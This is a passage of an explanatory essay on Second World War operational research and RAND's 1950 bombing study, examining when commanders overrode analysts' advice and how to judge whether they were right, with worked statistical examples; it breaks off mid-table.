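# When military commanders overrode operational research advice, and who was right

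## How operational research advice reached commanders

Operational research is the scientific study of military operations to advise commanders. It began in Britain in the late 1930s, when scientists working on the first radar stations began studying how the Royal Air Force (RAF) should use the equipment. During the Second World War the practice spread to the navy and the army, and to the United States, where it is usually called operations research. The scientists collected records of attacks, patrols and raids, worked out why some had gone better than others, and recommended changes in tactics, weapons or training.

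Many of these recommendations affected who would live. Flying bombers closer together meant more collisions but fewer losses to night fighters, and aircraft guarding merchant ships were unavailable to bomb factories. The scientists did the calculations, but an admiral, general or air marshal made the decision and occasionally rejected their advice. The famous overrides are usually told as stories of a narrow-minded officer and a clear-sighted scientist, which is accurate for some of them. In others, the two sides wanted different things or the calculation was wrong.

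### The first research sections

Scientists gained access to commanders through their work on radar. In 1936 a few RAF officers and one scientist, Basil Dickins, began experiments at Biggin Hill on guiding fighters to incoming bombers. Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired the Air Ministry's committee on air defence, had urged the experiments. By 1938 a team from the Bawdsey research station was studying how to turn erratic radar readings into usable tracks, and the term "operational research" dates from that work. According to the official history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the team was so useful in the air exercises of summer 1939 that Sir Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, asked for a permanent section at his headquarters.

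Putting civilians in an operational headquarters was unusual. But hardly anyone in uniform understood radar, and the RAF's technical officers tended to care more about the equipment than about how it affected air fighting. The civilians could also report the equipment's faults back to the laboratory.

Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had fought at Jutland as a young naval officer, did the most to spread the idea. In September 1940 he became scientific adviser to Anti-Aircraft Command, where he assembled a team of physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and surveyors. In March 1941 he moved to Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that patrolled the sea, and a research section opened there in June. Bomber Command's section followed in September under Dickins. In January 1942 Blackett went to the Admiralty to run operational research for the navy.

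The Americans copied the arrangement that year. The US Navy started a group to study the war against German submarines (U-boats), and Major General Ira Eaker set up a section in the Eighth Air Force, which was then arriving in England. Bomber Command's scientists trained Eaker's section, and Air & Space Forces Magazine describes its work on bombing accuracy and losses as similar to theirs. Unlike Bomber Command, the Americans also hired lawyers, on the theory that someone used to working with experts could master a new problem quickly.

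### Who advised and who decided

The US Navy drew on a note that Blackett wrote in 1941, "Scientists at the Operational Level". Under its division of labour, operational staffs supply the data and the military outlook, and scientists analyse the data and give advice. The best officers are too busy running the war to do detailed analysis, and much of it involves probability, in which few of them have any training. The scientists have to work in or near the operations room because the records are too secret to send anywhere else.

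Blackett wrote that numerical thinking could help to avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". In one of his examples, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but in action A scores two successes and B scores four. Whether B is the better weapon depends on how far such small numbers vary by luck. Suppose crews used the two weapons equally often, A really was 50 per cent better, and successes followed a Poisson distribution. A would still get two or fewer of the first six successes about 18 per cent of the time, so a commander who scrapped A on that evidence could easily be discarding the better weapon.

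In practice the head of an operational research section reported directly to the commander-in-chief and could see him when necessary, though his civil service grade made him junior to the officers who ran the other branches. According to the Air Ministry history, senior scientists rarely, if ever, did more than advise. Harold Larnder, who ran the sections at Fighter and then Coastal Command, reminded his staff in 1943 that serving officers "have something to offer which the scientist lacks".

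There was less agreement about how wide a range of questions scientists should advise on. McCue, reviewing Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*, quotes Blackett's claim that the scientists found most of the vital problems themselves, including the best size for a convoy, instead of waiting for officers to set them. Air Marshal Sir John Slessor admired operational research and wanted it to continue in peacetime, but he thought scientists should "stick to their lasts" on larger questions. Sometimes commanders received no advice. Coastal Command chose to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace its depth charge at a meeting that no scientist attended. The official history calls the choice almost certainly a mistake, but it was not a case of overriding advice.

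### Depth charges: one recommendation from start to finish

In 1941 Coastal Command's aircraft were finding U-boats but rarely sinking them. E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, reviewed the attacks made up to August. About 1 per cent had definitely sunk a U-boat, and another 2.5 per cent had probably sunk one.

The aircraft carried depth charges, explosives that go off at a chosen depth, usually 100 to 150 feet. Planners chose that setting by working out how deep a U-boat could go in the time between its disappearance and the aircraft's arrival overhead, which McCue puts at 50 seconds on average. But the boat could also turn and travel in any direction in that time, so a charge set to about the right depth would probably burst in the wrong place.

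Williams looked at the spread of cases behind the average. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. The crew knew where to aim in those attacks, but the charge sank far below the target before it exploded, because the RAF had set it for U-boats that had been under for longer, which it was least likely to hit. Williams estimated that a boat that was still visible or had just dived was about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer.

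He recommended giving up on the long-submerged boats, setting the charges to explode much nearer the surface and dropping them in a tighter pattern. The section also pressed for a stronger explosive. Tests suggested that the standard 250-pound charge would sink a U-boat only if it exploded within 15 to 20 feet. The chance of catching part of a boat within this lethal radius grows with the cube of the radius, so a 20 per cent increase would raise the kill rate by nearly three-quarters (1.2 cubed is 1.73).

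Very little could then happen for months, and much of the delay came from equipment and another service's priorities. The available fuses would not work at depths of less than 100 feet, and a fuse that fired at 25 feet did not arrive until July 1942. Torpex, the better explosive, came in April 1942. The Admiralty controlled the supply of explosives and gave priority to torpedoes and the navy's own anti-submarine mortar bombs. The gap between the report and the change is not by itself evidence of an obstinate air marshal. Coastal Command's air staff already knew that the surfaced U-boat was the target that mattered, and an RAF paper had made the point in December 1939.

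The share of attacks on visible U-boats that ended in a kill rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944. Williams deserves only part of the credit. Torpex made each charge deadlier, and a workable low-level bombsight came into use in mid-1943, although crews who judged the release by eye still sank more boats than crews who used a sight. According to the Air Ministry history, the section claimed only "a share of direct responsibility".

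### What commanders usually did with advice

The best evidence that advice reached commanders outside Coastal Command comes from Bomber Command, whose chief from February 1942, Sir Arthur Harris, has a reputation for ignoring experts. The historian Randall Wakelam read the notes that officers at Harris's headquarters wrote on the scientists' reports circulating there. In *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, Wakelam (2011) follows a July 1942 report on twelve failed or disappointing raids against Essen. It recommended more concentrated attacks, with selected crews dropping marker bombs on the aiming point. The officer in charge of operations replied that he could find no fault with the arguments and that they proved "the inefficacy of our present methods". Harris had the report sent to his groups and told them to brief crews from it before the next attack on Essen.

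Harris's headquarters also acted on advice that frightened people. The scientists found that bombers crossing a target close together lost fewer aircraft to the defences, and they wanted far denser raids than anyone had flown. Before the thousand-bomber raid on Cologne in May 1942, Harris asked how many aircraft would collide. The section answered no more than one an hour, and a later study of the raid put the loss from collisions at one aircraft.

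The end of evasive action is a similar case. Pilots under anti-aircraft fire, or flak, used to weave and change height over the target. Army experiments in October 1942 indicated that an aircraft was about as likely to be hit weaving as flying straight. Weaving also spoiled the bombing and made collisions more likely, and crews had to return to the same guns after a spoiled raid. On 5 May 1943 Harris told all his groups that evasive action over a heavily defended target was meaningless, though the advice that followed made an exception for aircraft caught in searchlights. He was easy to persuade because he already doubted the value of weaving and had asked for the inquiry himself.

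In early 1944 the section considered whether British crews should wear body armour, as American crews did. It calculated that armour would prevent one slight or moderate casualty per thousand man-sorties (one man flying one mission), and would probably do more harm than good because of its weight and the fatigue it caused. Headquarters accepted this advice as readily as it accepted advice to protect crews, and the RAF made no body armour for its aircrew. The advice may have been right, but the section's main survey of wounds, made a year earlier, covered only bombers that had returned. The scientists had to infer that few of the missing bombers had gone down because the pilot was hit.

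Wakelam's thesis, *Operational research in RAF Bomber Command, 1941-1945 (Britain)* (2006), concludes that Harris and his senior officers relied on the section in many important decisions. This is strong evidence against the caricature of Harris, because it rests on what officers wrote at the time. But it does not show what share of the section's advice was accepted, and written approval could come after a long delay. In February 1944 Dickins proposed splitting the bomber force and varying its routes to confuse German night fighters, and Harris answered "I agree" about two weeks later. According to the Air Ministry history, the section had long worried about stereotyped attacks and had already sent in a memorandum, but headquarters kept the old tactics until several bad nights had discredited them. The scientists also contributed to the delay because they had not been plotting enemy fighter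 movements on the same maps as the raids. On 30 March, eight days after the new instructions went out, Bomber Command attacked Nuremberg without following them and lost 95 of 795 aircraft.

Army scientists had more trouble getting their advice accepted. Copp (1994), in *Operation Research and 21 Army Group*, describes how RAF pilots firing rockets claimed to have destroyed 89 German tanks at the battle of Mortain in August 1944. The scientists searched the ground afterwards and found 43 tanks, seven of them with signs of a rocket hit. The air force accepted the facts in their report but declared that it would be wrong to base any change of weapons, tactics or doctrine on them. The two services later agreed to investigate such attacks jointly.

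### Who tells the stories

The history of operational research seems full of commanders who ignored advice, partly because the scientists involved wrote it. Those whose advice was rejected had a story to tell, and several of them wrote well. When a commander accepted advice, the scientist had little to complain about afterwards, and the result went into a tactical memorandum that few people would read.

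Freeman Dyson, later a celebrated physicist, worked in Bomber Command's section and argued without success for removing the gun turrets from its bombers. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, he called Dickins "a very spineless character" who never told Harris anything unwelcome. Dickins himself said that Harris and his deputy always welcomed frank opinions. Both men had reasons to favour their own versions. Dyson's claim is hard to reconcile with the Essen report, in which headquarters was told that its methods were not working. But the reports that reached Harris cannot show whether Dickins softened or held back other advice.

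Accounts of successful advice need the same care. The official history drew mainly on the research sections' accounts of their own work, and popular retellings give the scientists more credit still. Coastal Command repainted its black aircraft white, which made them harder for U-boats to see, and HistoryNet presents this as confirming a hypothesis of Blackett's. But according to the Air Ministry's account, one of the command's own groups had asked in the spring of 1941 to replace the black with light blue, and the scientists encouraged experiments already under way.

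Late in 1943 Charles Ellis, the army's scientific adviser, asked General Bernard Montgomery whether he would like a small team of scientists to observe his battles. Montgomery is supposed to have replied, "I observe my own battles." Copp takes the line from the recollections of Basil Schonland, the physicist who then became Montgomery's scientific adviser. Montgomery had not objected to Schonland's appointment or to a larger research section.

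## How to tell why an override happened and whether it was right

A commander overrides a recommendation by rejecting it, or by following it late or in part. One reason is a value disagreement, in which the commander and the scientists accept the same forecast but weigh the outcomes differently. Another is a commander's error, a decision the commander would have reversed, by their own values, had they reasoned correctly from the evidence available. A third is model misspecification, in which the scientists have a fact wrong or have chosen the wrong objective (the quantity they try to maximize or minimize), and would correct the fault if someone showed it to them.

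Sometimes the commander knows something the analysts have not been told. Dyson (2006), in *A Failure of Intelligence*, recalls that early in 1944 the RAF's 218 Squadron, which specialised in small, precise attacks, stopped bombing to train for Operation GLIMMER, a deception planned for the night before the Normandy landings. The aircraft would circle low over the Channel dropping metal foil, so that German radar operators would think a fleet was heading for the Pas de Calais. Sebastian Pease, a scientist in Bomber Command's research section, helped to plan the operation and told his colleagues nothing about it. An analyst who scored squadrons by bombs on target could reasonably have recommended sending 218 Squadron back to bombing, and the commander would have been right to refuse.

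### One choice, several explanations

Suppose analysts compare two plans of attack. Plan A has a 0.8 probability of success, with 20 lives lost. Plan B has a 0.6 probability of success, with 5 lives lost. The analysts treat success as worth 100 lives, perhaps because destroying the target would prevent about that many deaths later. They score each plan by multiplying its probability of success by 100 and subtracting the number of lives lost. Plan A scores 60 and plan B scores 55, so they recommend A. The commander chooses B.

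The commander may think success is worth only 50 lives. Plan A then scores 20 and plan B scores 25. Plan A costs 15 more lives than B and adds 0.2 to the chance of success, or 75 lives for each additional success. Anyone who values success at less than 75 lives should therefore choose B. No calculation can determine whether 50 or 100 is the better figure.

Or the commander may agree that success is worth 100 lives but doubt the analysts' estimate that plan A has a 0.8 chance of success. If the real chance is 0.7, A scores 50 and B still scores 55. If the analysts took their 0.8 from attacks in clear weather and cloud is forecast for this one, they misspecified the model. If the commander puts the chance at 0.7 because of a decoded enemy signal that the analysts aren't allowed to see, the reason for the override is private information.

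A commander who accepts all the analysts' numbers can still choose plan B by mistake. Each additional success under plan A means 75 more deaths, so A is the better choice for a commander who values a success at 100 lives. But dividing total deaths by total successes gives 25 lives per success for A and about 8 for B, which makes B look better. A commander who chose B for this reason would probably switch to A after seeing the figure for the additional successes.

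Two small differences can also combine to cause an override. Suppose the commander values success at 80 lives and puts plan A's chance at 0.77. Either change alone would leave A ahead, but together they put B ahead by 43 to 41.6. The override would then depend on both the difference in values and the difference about facts.

### Questions that separate the explanations

The most useful question is whether the commander and the analysts both accepted the forecast. If they did, the override may have happened because they valued the outcomes differently, because the model had the wrong objective, or because the commander reasoned badly. It also helps to know whether the analysts would have accepted the commander's correction, and whether the commander would have reversed the decision if the evidence had been presented properly.

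| Explanation | Do both sides accept the forecast? | Would the analysts accept the correction? | Would the commander reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value disagreement | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong fact in the model | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong objective in the model | Often | Yes | No |
| Private information | No | Yes, if they could be told | No |
| Commander's error | Sometimes | No | Yes |

A wrong objective is the hardest cause to tell from a value disagreement, because both can appear as an argument over the same number. Analysts who reached 100 lives by counting one benefit twice would correct the figure, but if they understood what it meant and defended it, the commander disagreed with them about values.

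The people involved are dead, so historians have to answer these questions from minutes written at the time, what the commander did when better evidence arrived, and later recollections. Recollections are the weakest evidence because a commander who made a mistake may afterwards describe it as a matter of principle.

Looking at a series of similar decisions would help show why a commander overrode advice. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models people choosing from an algorithm's shortlist. It calls people "misaligned" if their true preferences differ from the algorithm's, and "noisy" if they cannot always recognise their own preferences. In the model, noisy people are more likely to rank two options correctly than to reverse them, so their true ranking can be inferred from many choices. By the same reasoning, a commander whose overrides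 always favour fewer casualties probably has different values from the analysts, while overrides scattered in both directions look more like misjudgement. This is only a rough guide, because a repeated reasoning error, such as habitually dividing deaths by successes, would also produce overrides in one direction, and few wartime commanders faced the same choice often enough to leave a pattern.

Song and colleagues also show that an adviser with different preferences can be useful. In their example, Alice chooses among three routes and has a 10 per cent chance of confusing the best with the second best. A map program ranks the routes differently from her, but it shows her only her best and worst options, so she always chooses correctly. A commander who disagrees with the scientists' values may still gain from reading their reports.

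### Sound decisions and good outcomes

Whether a decision was sound depends on what the commander knew, or could have found out, when making it, but how it turned out also depends on luck. A commander who picks plan B through bad arithmetic will still succeed 60 per cent of the time, with only five deaths, and most people would then call it a good decision. A commander who correctly picks plan A will fail one time in five and lose 20 people without achieving the objective.

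The battle of the Dogger Bank, in January 1915, shows how badly an outcome can mislead. Five British battlecruisers, fast warships with heavy guns and thin armour, were chasing a smaller German force. A muddled signal from the British flagship led the other ships to abandon the chase and concentrate on the already crippled *Blücher*. The British sank it and lost no ships, but many of them thought the signal had deprived them of a much larger victory. Their commander, David Beatty, dismissed the threat from German shells and wrote, "I am sure we can stand a lot of it."

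In *Weighing the Fog of War*, MacKay, Price and Wood simulated the battle millions of times. Each simulated shell had some chance of hitting, and each hit had some chance of disabling a gun turret and a small chance of destroying the ship. They took their starting estimates from Dogger Bank and Jutland combined. They kept the runs whose hits, lost turrets and lost ships came close to the real figures, used those runs to improve the estimates, and repeated the process. This method is called approximate Bayesian computation.

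The simulation reproduced the number of hits well, but in the typical run the British had lost a ship by 11 o'clock. They might have lost three in a longer battle. The muddled signal almost certainly saved British ships. The Germans, who nearly lost *Seydlitz* to an ammunition fire, changed how they handled their propellant. The British flagship, *Lion*, came close to a similar fire, and the Admiralty issued a warning about the danger, but British crews went on much as before, and three of their battlecruisers blew up at Jutland in 1916.

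That conclusion depends on using Jutland to estimate the risk at Dogger Bank. If British crews had become much more careless with ammunition between the two battles, the simulation would exaggerate the danger in 1915. MacKay and colleagues think that practice had hardly changed, and the surviving records support them. In a later talk, *Killing Captain Hindsight*, MacKay (2022) said that a mismatch between a simulation and the actual outcome means that the model is wrong, its parameters are very wrong, or something improbable happened. He argued that historians should compare what commanders believed about the odds with the real odds, not only with what happened.

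### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Judging whether an override was right requires estimating what would have happened if the commander had followed the advice, because the record shows only the result of the override. Studies of people who override algorithms have the same problem.

The best wartime evidence came from using both options at once under similar conditions. Bomber Command used a de-icing paste called Kilfrost, which took a long time to spread and added weight. According to the Air Ministry history, half the force put it on the front edges of all the wings and control surfaces, and the other half put it only on the control surfaces. Losses did not differ, so the command chose to treat only the control surfaces. Because both halves flew during the same period, many other explanations for any difference in losses could be ruled out.

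Usually the scientists could only compare groups that had chosen different tactics. No. 5 Group, a Bomber Command formation, encouraged its gunners to fire first at suspected night fighters. The research section compared No. 5 Group's record with No. 1 Group's over the four months before the change and the four months after it. It concluded that opening fire too readily increased the risk of attack, and that bombers were also shooting at one another.

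A simple before-and-after comparison would have been unreliable because German fighters had begun to roam freely over the target at about the same time. Including No. 1 Group accounts for any change that affected both groups equally, but not for one that affected No. 5 Group more, such as being sent to more dangerous targets.

The answer can also depend on which aircraft or crews the analysts count. After heavy Halifax losses in autumn 1942, the section studied pilots who had gone missing. Those who had made fewer than three introductory trips, either as second pilot or on beginners' operations, had lasted about two operations against main targets, while those who had made six had lasted about eight. In response, Bomber Command gave Halifax pilots more preparation. Dyson later compared experienced and inexperienced crews on the same operations and found that experience made no difference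 to their losses. He complained that the command never accepted this result, but its own scientists had earlier told it the opposite.

Dyson's comparison was the better one, because a study of missing pilots leaves out everyone who survived. Suppose that every pilot has a 5 per cent chance of being shot down on each operation, whatever their training. If one group has had time to fly only four operations, its missing pilots will have gone down on operation 2.4 on average. If a group with more training has had time for 16, the average will be 7.4. The extra training would appear to triple the number of operations a pilot lasted, even though it had no effect. The Air Ministry's account does not show that this happened in 1942, but its figures cannot rule it out. Neither those figures nor Dyson's comparison shows that the additional training was useless, since Dyson compared crews by their experience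 of operations, not their training.

Later records can correct the facts people relied on in their arguments at the time. In the winter of 1943–44, cloud hid Berlin for weeks, so Bomber Command could not photograph the damage from its raids. Investigators could examine bombed targets only after Allied armies had captured them. The post-war figure for shipping sunk by U-boats in 1941 is somewhat higher than the wartime estimates.

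Some wartime estimates held up well. The section had long advised that flying bombers closer together would cause few losses from collisions, but it had to guess how many aircraft went down after colliding over enemy territory. By late 1944 bombers were crossing liberated countries in similar conditions, which made collisions easier to trace. The section found that 64 per cent of aircraft that collided over enemy territory went missing, which agreed with its earlier estimates. Between April 1944 and January 1945, losses from collisions never exceeded 0.25 per cent of sorties (individual flights by one aircraft). But captured records and surveys show only what happened under the policy that was followed, so someone still has to work out what would have happened under the alternative.

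Where a campaign consisted of many similar days, statisticians can simulate new campaigns by drawing days at random from the real record, allowing the same day to appear more than once. Fagan, Horwood and colleagues did this for the air fighting of 1940 in *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (2020). They made some kinds of day more likely to be drawn, to represent a different German strategy, and counted Britain's fighter pilots in each simulated campaign. If the number stayed below a threshold for ten days before a suitable tide, they assumed that Germany would invade.

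Nobody knows the right threshold, so Fagan and colleagues set it to match what a historian already believed about Britain's chance of winning the real battle. They then tested how far that chance would have fallen if the Luftwaffe had kept attacking airfields instead of switching to London in September. The size of the fall is more informative than the starting figure. A historian who had put the chance at 50 per cent should lower it to about 9 per cent for this scenario, and one who had put it at 97.7 per cent should lower it to about 64 per cent.

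Some historians argue that when the Luftwaffe switched to bombing London, it believed the British fighters had already withdrawn north of the Thames. If so, the switch may have been a reasonable choice based on bad intelligence rather than a commander's error in the sense used here.

Fagan and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if one day's fighting does not affect the next, and that it cannot include anything that never happened, such as a new British response to heavier attacks on airfields. They also tested more typical weather for 1940, which raised Britain's chance from 50 to 58 per cent. The increase was probably almost all spurious, because the weather had varied with the phases of the battle, but nothing in the output showed this.

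A simulation can also test tactics that nobody used. Lloyd (2021), in *Tactics and Operational Research in the Battle of the Atlantic in WWII*, modelled the attack on convoy SC107 in November 1942 and compared the model with the recorded torpedo hits. He then had the simulated U-boats attack together instead of one at a time, and each sank far more ships. Lloyd suggests that the tactic could have brought Germany a temporary victory in the Atlantic.

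An analyst can check the model of the real attack against the records of SC107, but no records exist for the attack that never took place. Extending one night's result to a whole campaign requires further guesses about training, Allied countermeasures and the supply of U-boats. Fagan, Horwood and colleagues (2023) distrust such long chains of guesses in *Quantifying Counterfactual Military History*. RockyMountainNavy's review, *Book Shelf 25-1* (2025), quotes their comparison of "exuberant" counterfactuals to "playing a board game with history-shaped pieces". For most overrides, it is safest to change one decision and follow its effects for a short time.

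### MONICA: testing whether the crews were right

Dyson carried out one such test on a decision that bomber crews had made for themselves. MONICA was a radar in the tail of a bomber that squealed over the intercom when another aircraft came up behind. According to *Monica*, a memoir in the IBCC Digital Archive, 9 Squadron's gunners felt more confident than usual with it on a raid in August 1943. But the radar also picked up friendly bombers, and with hundreds of them nearby, a night fighter could hide among their signals, according to Aircrew Remembered, a website about wartime airmen. Dyson says that crews usually switched MONICA off so that they could talk to one another.

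Dyson wanted to know whether MONICA saved lives. Comparing all bombers with and without it would have been misleading, because the RAF had given it mainly to Halifaxes, which usually had higher loss rates than Lancasters, and tended to send the two types to different targets. He therefore compared aircraft of the same type on the same raid. For each group, he calculated how many MONICA aircraft would have gone missing if the device made no difference and subtracted that from the number that did go missing. He then added up the differences.

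Dyson describes the method in words. In standard notation, suppose that N aircraft of one type fly on a raid, m of them carry MONICA, and L go missing, of which O carried MONICA. If the device has no effect, the expected number of MONICA losses is

E = L × m / N

and the variance, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move the result, is

V = L × (m / N) × (1 − m / N) × (N − L) / (N − 1).

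Adding O − E over all the comparisons gives the total difference. The square root of the sum of V is its standard deviation, the typical size of a difference due to chance. A total about two standard deviations or more below zero would be good evidence that MONICA saved aircraft.

Here are two raids with invented numbers:

| | Halifaxes, raid 1 | Lancasters, raid 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (N) | 100 | 200 | 300 |
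| Carrying MONICA (m) | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Missing (L) | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Missing with MONICA (O) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Expected with MONICA (E) | 8.0 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| O − E | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Variance (V) | 1.45 | 0.94 | 2.39 |

MONICA looks dangerous only when the raids are combined. Overall, 8.3 per cent of aircraft with it went missing, against 3.3 per cent of those without it. But most of the MONICA aircraft were Halifaxes on the more dangerous raid, where the loss rate was 10 per cent with or without the device. Taking the raids separately leaves a difference of only 0.8 aircraft, which chance could easily produce, since it is about half the standard deviation of 1.5.

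Dyson's real total was similar. MONICA aircraft had slightly more losses than expected, but the difference was less than one standard deviation. He concluded that the device was "statistically worthless" and that the crews had been right to switch it off.

The result is good evidence that fitting MONICA to bombers, as crews used it, did not save many of them. It is weaker evidence about whether the device worked, because if most crews had switched it off, bombers with and without it would have had similar losses even if it worked well when switched on. Dyson could also have missed a small benefit. In the invented example, a device that prevented one loss in ten would change the total by less than one aircraft, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Dyson had many more raids to work with, but his account does not give the totals needed to work out how small an effect he could have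 detected.

MONICA also endangered bombers in a way that Dyson's account of the test does not mention, because the Germans could detect its transmissions. They had recovered sets from crashed bombers by March 1943, and they developed a receiver called Flensburg. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) explains that Flensburg let night fighters home on MONICA's signals. It entered service in early 1944. The British obtained one that July, when a lost German pilot landed at Woodbridge in Suffolk, as Aircrew Remembered recounts. The RAF then withdrew MONICA from its bombers.

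The general risk was known. The Air Ministry history notes that when the research section considered putting radio jammers in aircraft, it had to allow for the chance that the enemy would use the signal to find and destroy the bomber. Nobody knows how many aircraft were lost because fighters homed on MONICA. Aircrew Remembered repeats a claim by the aviation writer Bill Gunston that MONICA caused more bomber losses than any other single device. Dyson's figures do not support so large an effect on the aircraft that carried it, but they are not conclusive. Raids flown before Flensburg entered service would provide no evidence about homing. Also, a fighter that followed MONICA's signal into a bomber stream could shoot down a bomber that didn't carry the device, which would raise losses in both of the groups Dyson was comparing.

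The crews had private information about how often the alarm sounded for no good reason and how much it interfered with talking to one another. Given that information, switching the alarm off was sensible. They did not know about Flensburg, so any protection they gained by silencing the transmitter was luck.

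## When the model pursued the wrong objective

In 1950 the US Air Force rejected the first major study it received from RAND, a research organisation it funded. RAND's analysts had looked for the bomber force that would do the most damage to the Soviet Union within a fixed budget. They gave no weight to the crews' lives and recommended an attack in which many airmen would die. The Air Force objected to this, but the study had other faults, and the generals already wanted a different aircraft.

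### RAND's plan for bombing the Soviet Union

RAND opened in 1946 inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. It became independent two years later because an aircraft maker had an obvious interest in which weapons its analysts favoured. RAND's staff practised systems analysis, which was related to operational research but broader. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957), by Kahn and Mann of RAND, explains that wartime scientists had usually studied how to use existing equipment for a definite purpose. A systems analyst had to choose equipment for a war that might be fifteen years away, sometimes without a definite objective. Kahn and Mann thought almost any honest and competent person could do useful wartime research, but that such people often did badly at systems analysis.

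After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike. Edwin Paxson, who had earlier modelled a duel between a submarine and a destroyer, led the project, the Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis. This account comes from Banzhaf (2013), *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, which draws on RAND memoranda and earlier histories.

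Paxson's team wanted the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage. They had a fixed number of dollars to buy, operate and maintain the force, and a fixed amount of fissile material for the bombs. If x stands for one possible mix, the problem was to

maximise D(x), subject to C(x) ≤ B and F(x) ≤ M,

where D is the damage, C the cost in dollars, F the fissile material used, and B and M the amounts available. The number of crew members killed does not appear anywhere in the problem.

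The team compared more than 400,000 configurations, using hundreds of equations. The analysts simulated a duel for each encounter with the enemy, having first modelled these duels in a room for studying air combat. In 1950 they recommended filling the skies with cheap, vulnerable propeller aircraft, many of them decoys without nuclear weapons, to overwhelm the Soviet air defences. They expected high losses, but thought enough bombers would reach their targets.

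### What was wrong with it

Many of the Air Force's senior officers were former pilots, and they were offended that the model placed no value on the crews' lives. The omission also favoured cheap propeller bombers over the newer turbojets that the Air Force preferred.

The officers found other errors. RAND had assumed that the bombers would operate only from North America, although the real plans had them refuelling at bases overseas. It had also assumed that the United States would have time for only one strike. According to Banzhaf, both assumptions biased the analysis towards propeller aircraft. If there is only one strike, a bomber that comes home has no further use, so there is little reason to pay for one that is likely to survive. By the same reasoning, the crews had no value even as a military resource, since they would not fly another mission.

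The simulated duels were also far too deadly. They produced kill ratios of 60 per cent, when experience in the Second World War suggested about 2 per cent. A bomber that has to survive three duels has a 6 per cent chance at the simulated rate and a 94 per cent chance at the wartime rate. When interception is nearly always fatal, the best protection is to give the defenders too many targets, so this error probably favoured the decoys too. The wartime figure described an older generation of aircraft, and the right figure for a future war might have been higher, but the analysts needed a very good reason to make it thirty times higher.

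Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, found another fault in the study, which combined a large budget with a fixed stock of fissile material. Once the analysts had used all the material, they could spend the remaining money only on more aircraft, many of which would serve little purpose except to be shot down. But the study was planning a force for the distant future, and by then the same money could have bought more fissile material.

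### Was the Air Force right to refuse?

RAND had given the crews some consideration. In three alternative versions of the model, the analysts minimised dollars spent, tons of aircraft lost and lives lost, respectively, for each unit of damage. Banzhaf does not give the results. If the propeller force also lost the fewest lives for the damage it did, concern for the crews was no reason to prefer jets, but if a jet force lost fewer, RAND's own work contained evidence against its recommendation.

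Even the version that minimised lives lost would not have told the Air Force what to buy. Here are two forces with invented numbers, which cost the same and use the same amount of fissile material:

| | Propeller force | Jet force |
|---|---|---|
| Units of damage | 100 | 80 |
| Crew members killed | 2,000 | 400 |
| Killed per unit of damage | 20 | 5 |

An analyst who maximises damage will choose the propeller force, however many people die. An analyst who minimises deaths per unit of damage will choose the jets, however important the extra damage is. The propeller force does 20 more units of damage and loses 1,600 more people, or 80 for each additional unit, and the commander has to decide whether a unit is worth that many lives. Neither of the analysts' objectives reveals this choice. (Both also leave out the people under the bombs, whose deaths need an exchange rate of their own.)

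RAND's economists accepted almost immediately that leaving out the crews was a mistake, which suggests that the problem was a wrong objective rather than a disagreement about values. On 15 June 1950 Hirshleifer wrote to Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, that training a replacement airman might cost $10,000, but planners might prefer to lose $15,000 worth of equipment if that would save the man. He argued that there must be some limit to what they would give up, and that they should value the loss of a man at that limit, "cold-blooded as it may sound". The following January he and five colleagues, including Hitch, wrote that the lives of military personnel had "intrinsic value over and above the investment they represent".

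RAND had a strong reason to agree with the Air Force, its main customer, since its first big study could easily have been its last. Edward Quade, Paxson's assistant, rushed out a narrower study that adopted the Air Force's plan of attack and allowed for several strikes. RAND also cut the proposal for its next project, on air defence, from about 100 pages to 16. Edward Barlow, who led that project, admitted in the proposal that factors which analysts could not yet quantify "tend to be omitted from serious consideration". RAND (1951) set out the main assumptions of its air defence study and invited the Air Force to scrutinise them.

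Tact may explain some of this. But Hirshleifer's memorandum was internal, and RAND's economists were still working on the problem ten years later, when the Air Force's anger could hardly have been the reason. They had left lives out because they did not know how to measure them, and nobody at RAND seems to have defended zero as the right value, so the objective was wrong by the analysts' own standards. The evidence is weaker for Paxson, because most of what Banzhaf quotes comes from economists, who had a professional interest in faults that economics could fix.

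RAND's later work also dealt with some of the factual errors. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) studied where to locate the bases, considering how each choice would affect the cost of reaching targets, the number of bombers lost to enemy fighters and the number destroyed on the ground. Johnson and Thompson (1953), in *A sensitivity study of a strategic air attack situation*, still assumed a single strike, but this may have been a reasonable simplification because they were studying the value of intelligence about Soviet defences.

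So the Air Force was right to refuse the recommendation, but that does not prove it was right about jets. Correcting the several errors that favoured propeller aircraft would not necessarily have made jets win, and no war ever tested either force. Engineers could study the question on its merits. *The B-52 and Jet Propulsion*, a history of how that bomber came to have jet engines, includes Boeing's comparison of a turbojet design with a turboprop, in which a gas turbine drives a propeller.

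### The criterion problem

RAND analysts began to call their difficulty the "criterion problem". They had to find one measurable quantity to represent what the Air Force wanted and another for what it was giving up. Hirshleifer compared this with running a business. A firm can maximise its profit because its sales and costs are both in dollars, but damage to an enemy and the life of a navigator have no market price.

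The economists' first solution was to stop looking for a single best answer. An analyst could find the cheapest way of doing a given amount of damage for each possible number of deaths, discard every plan that was worse than another in both cost and lives, and show officials what remained. Economists call the remaining plans the efficient frontier. Suppose that four plans would do the same damage:

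| Plan | Cost | Crew members killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 billion | 2,000 |
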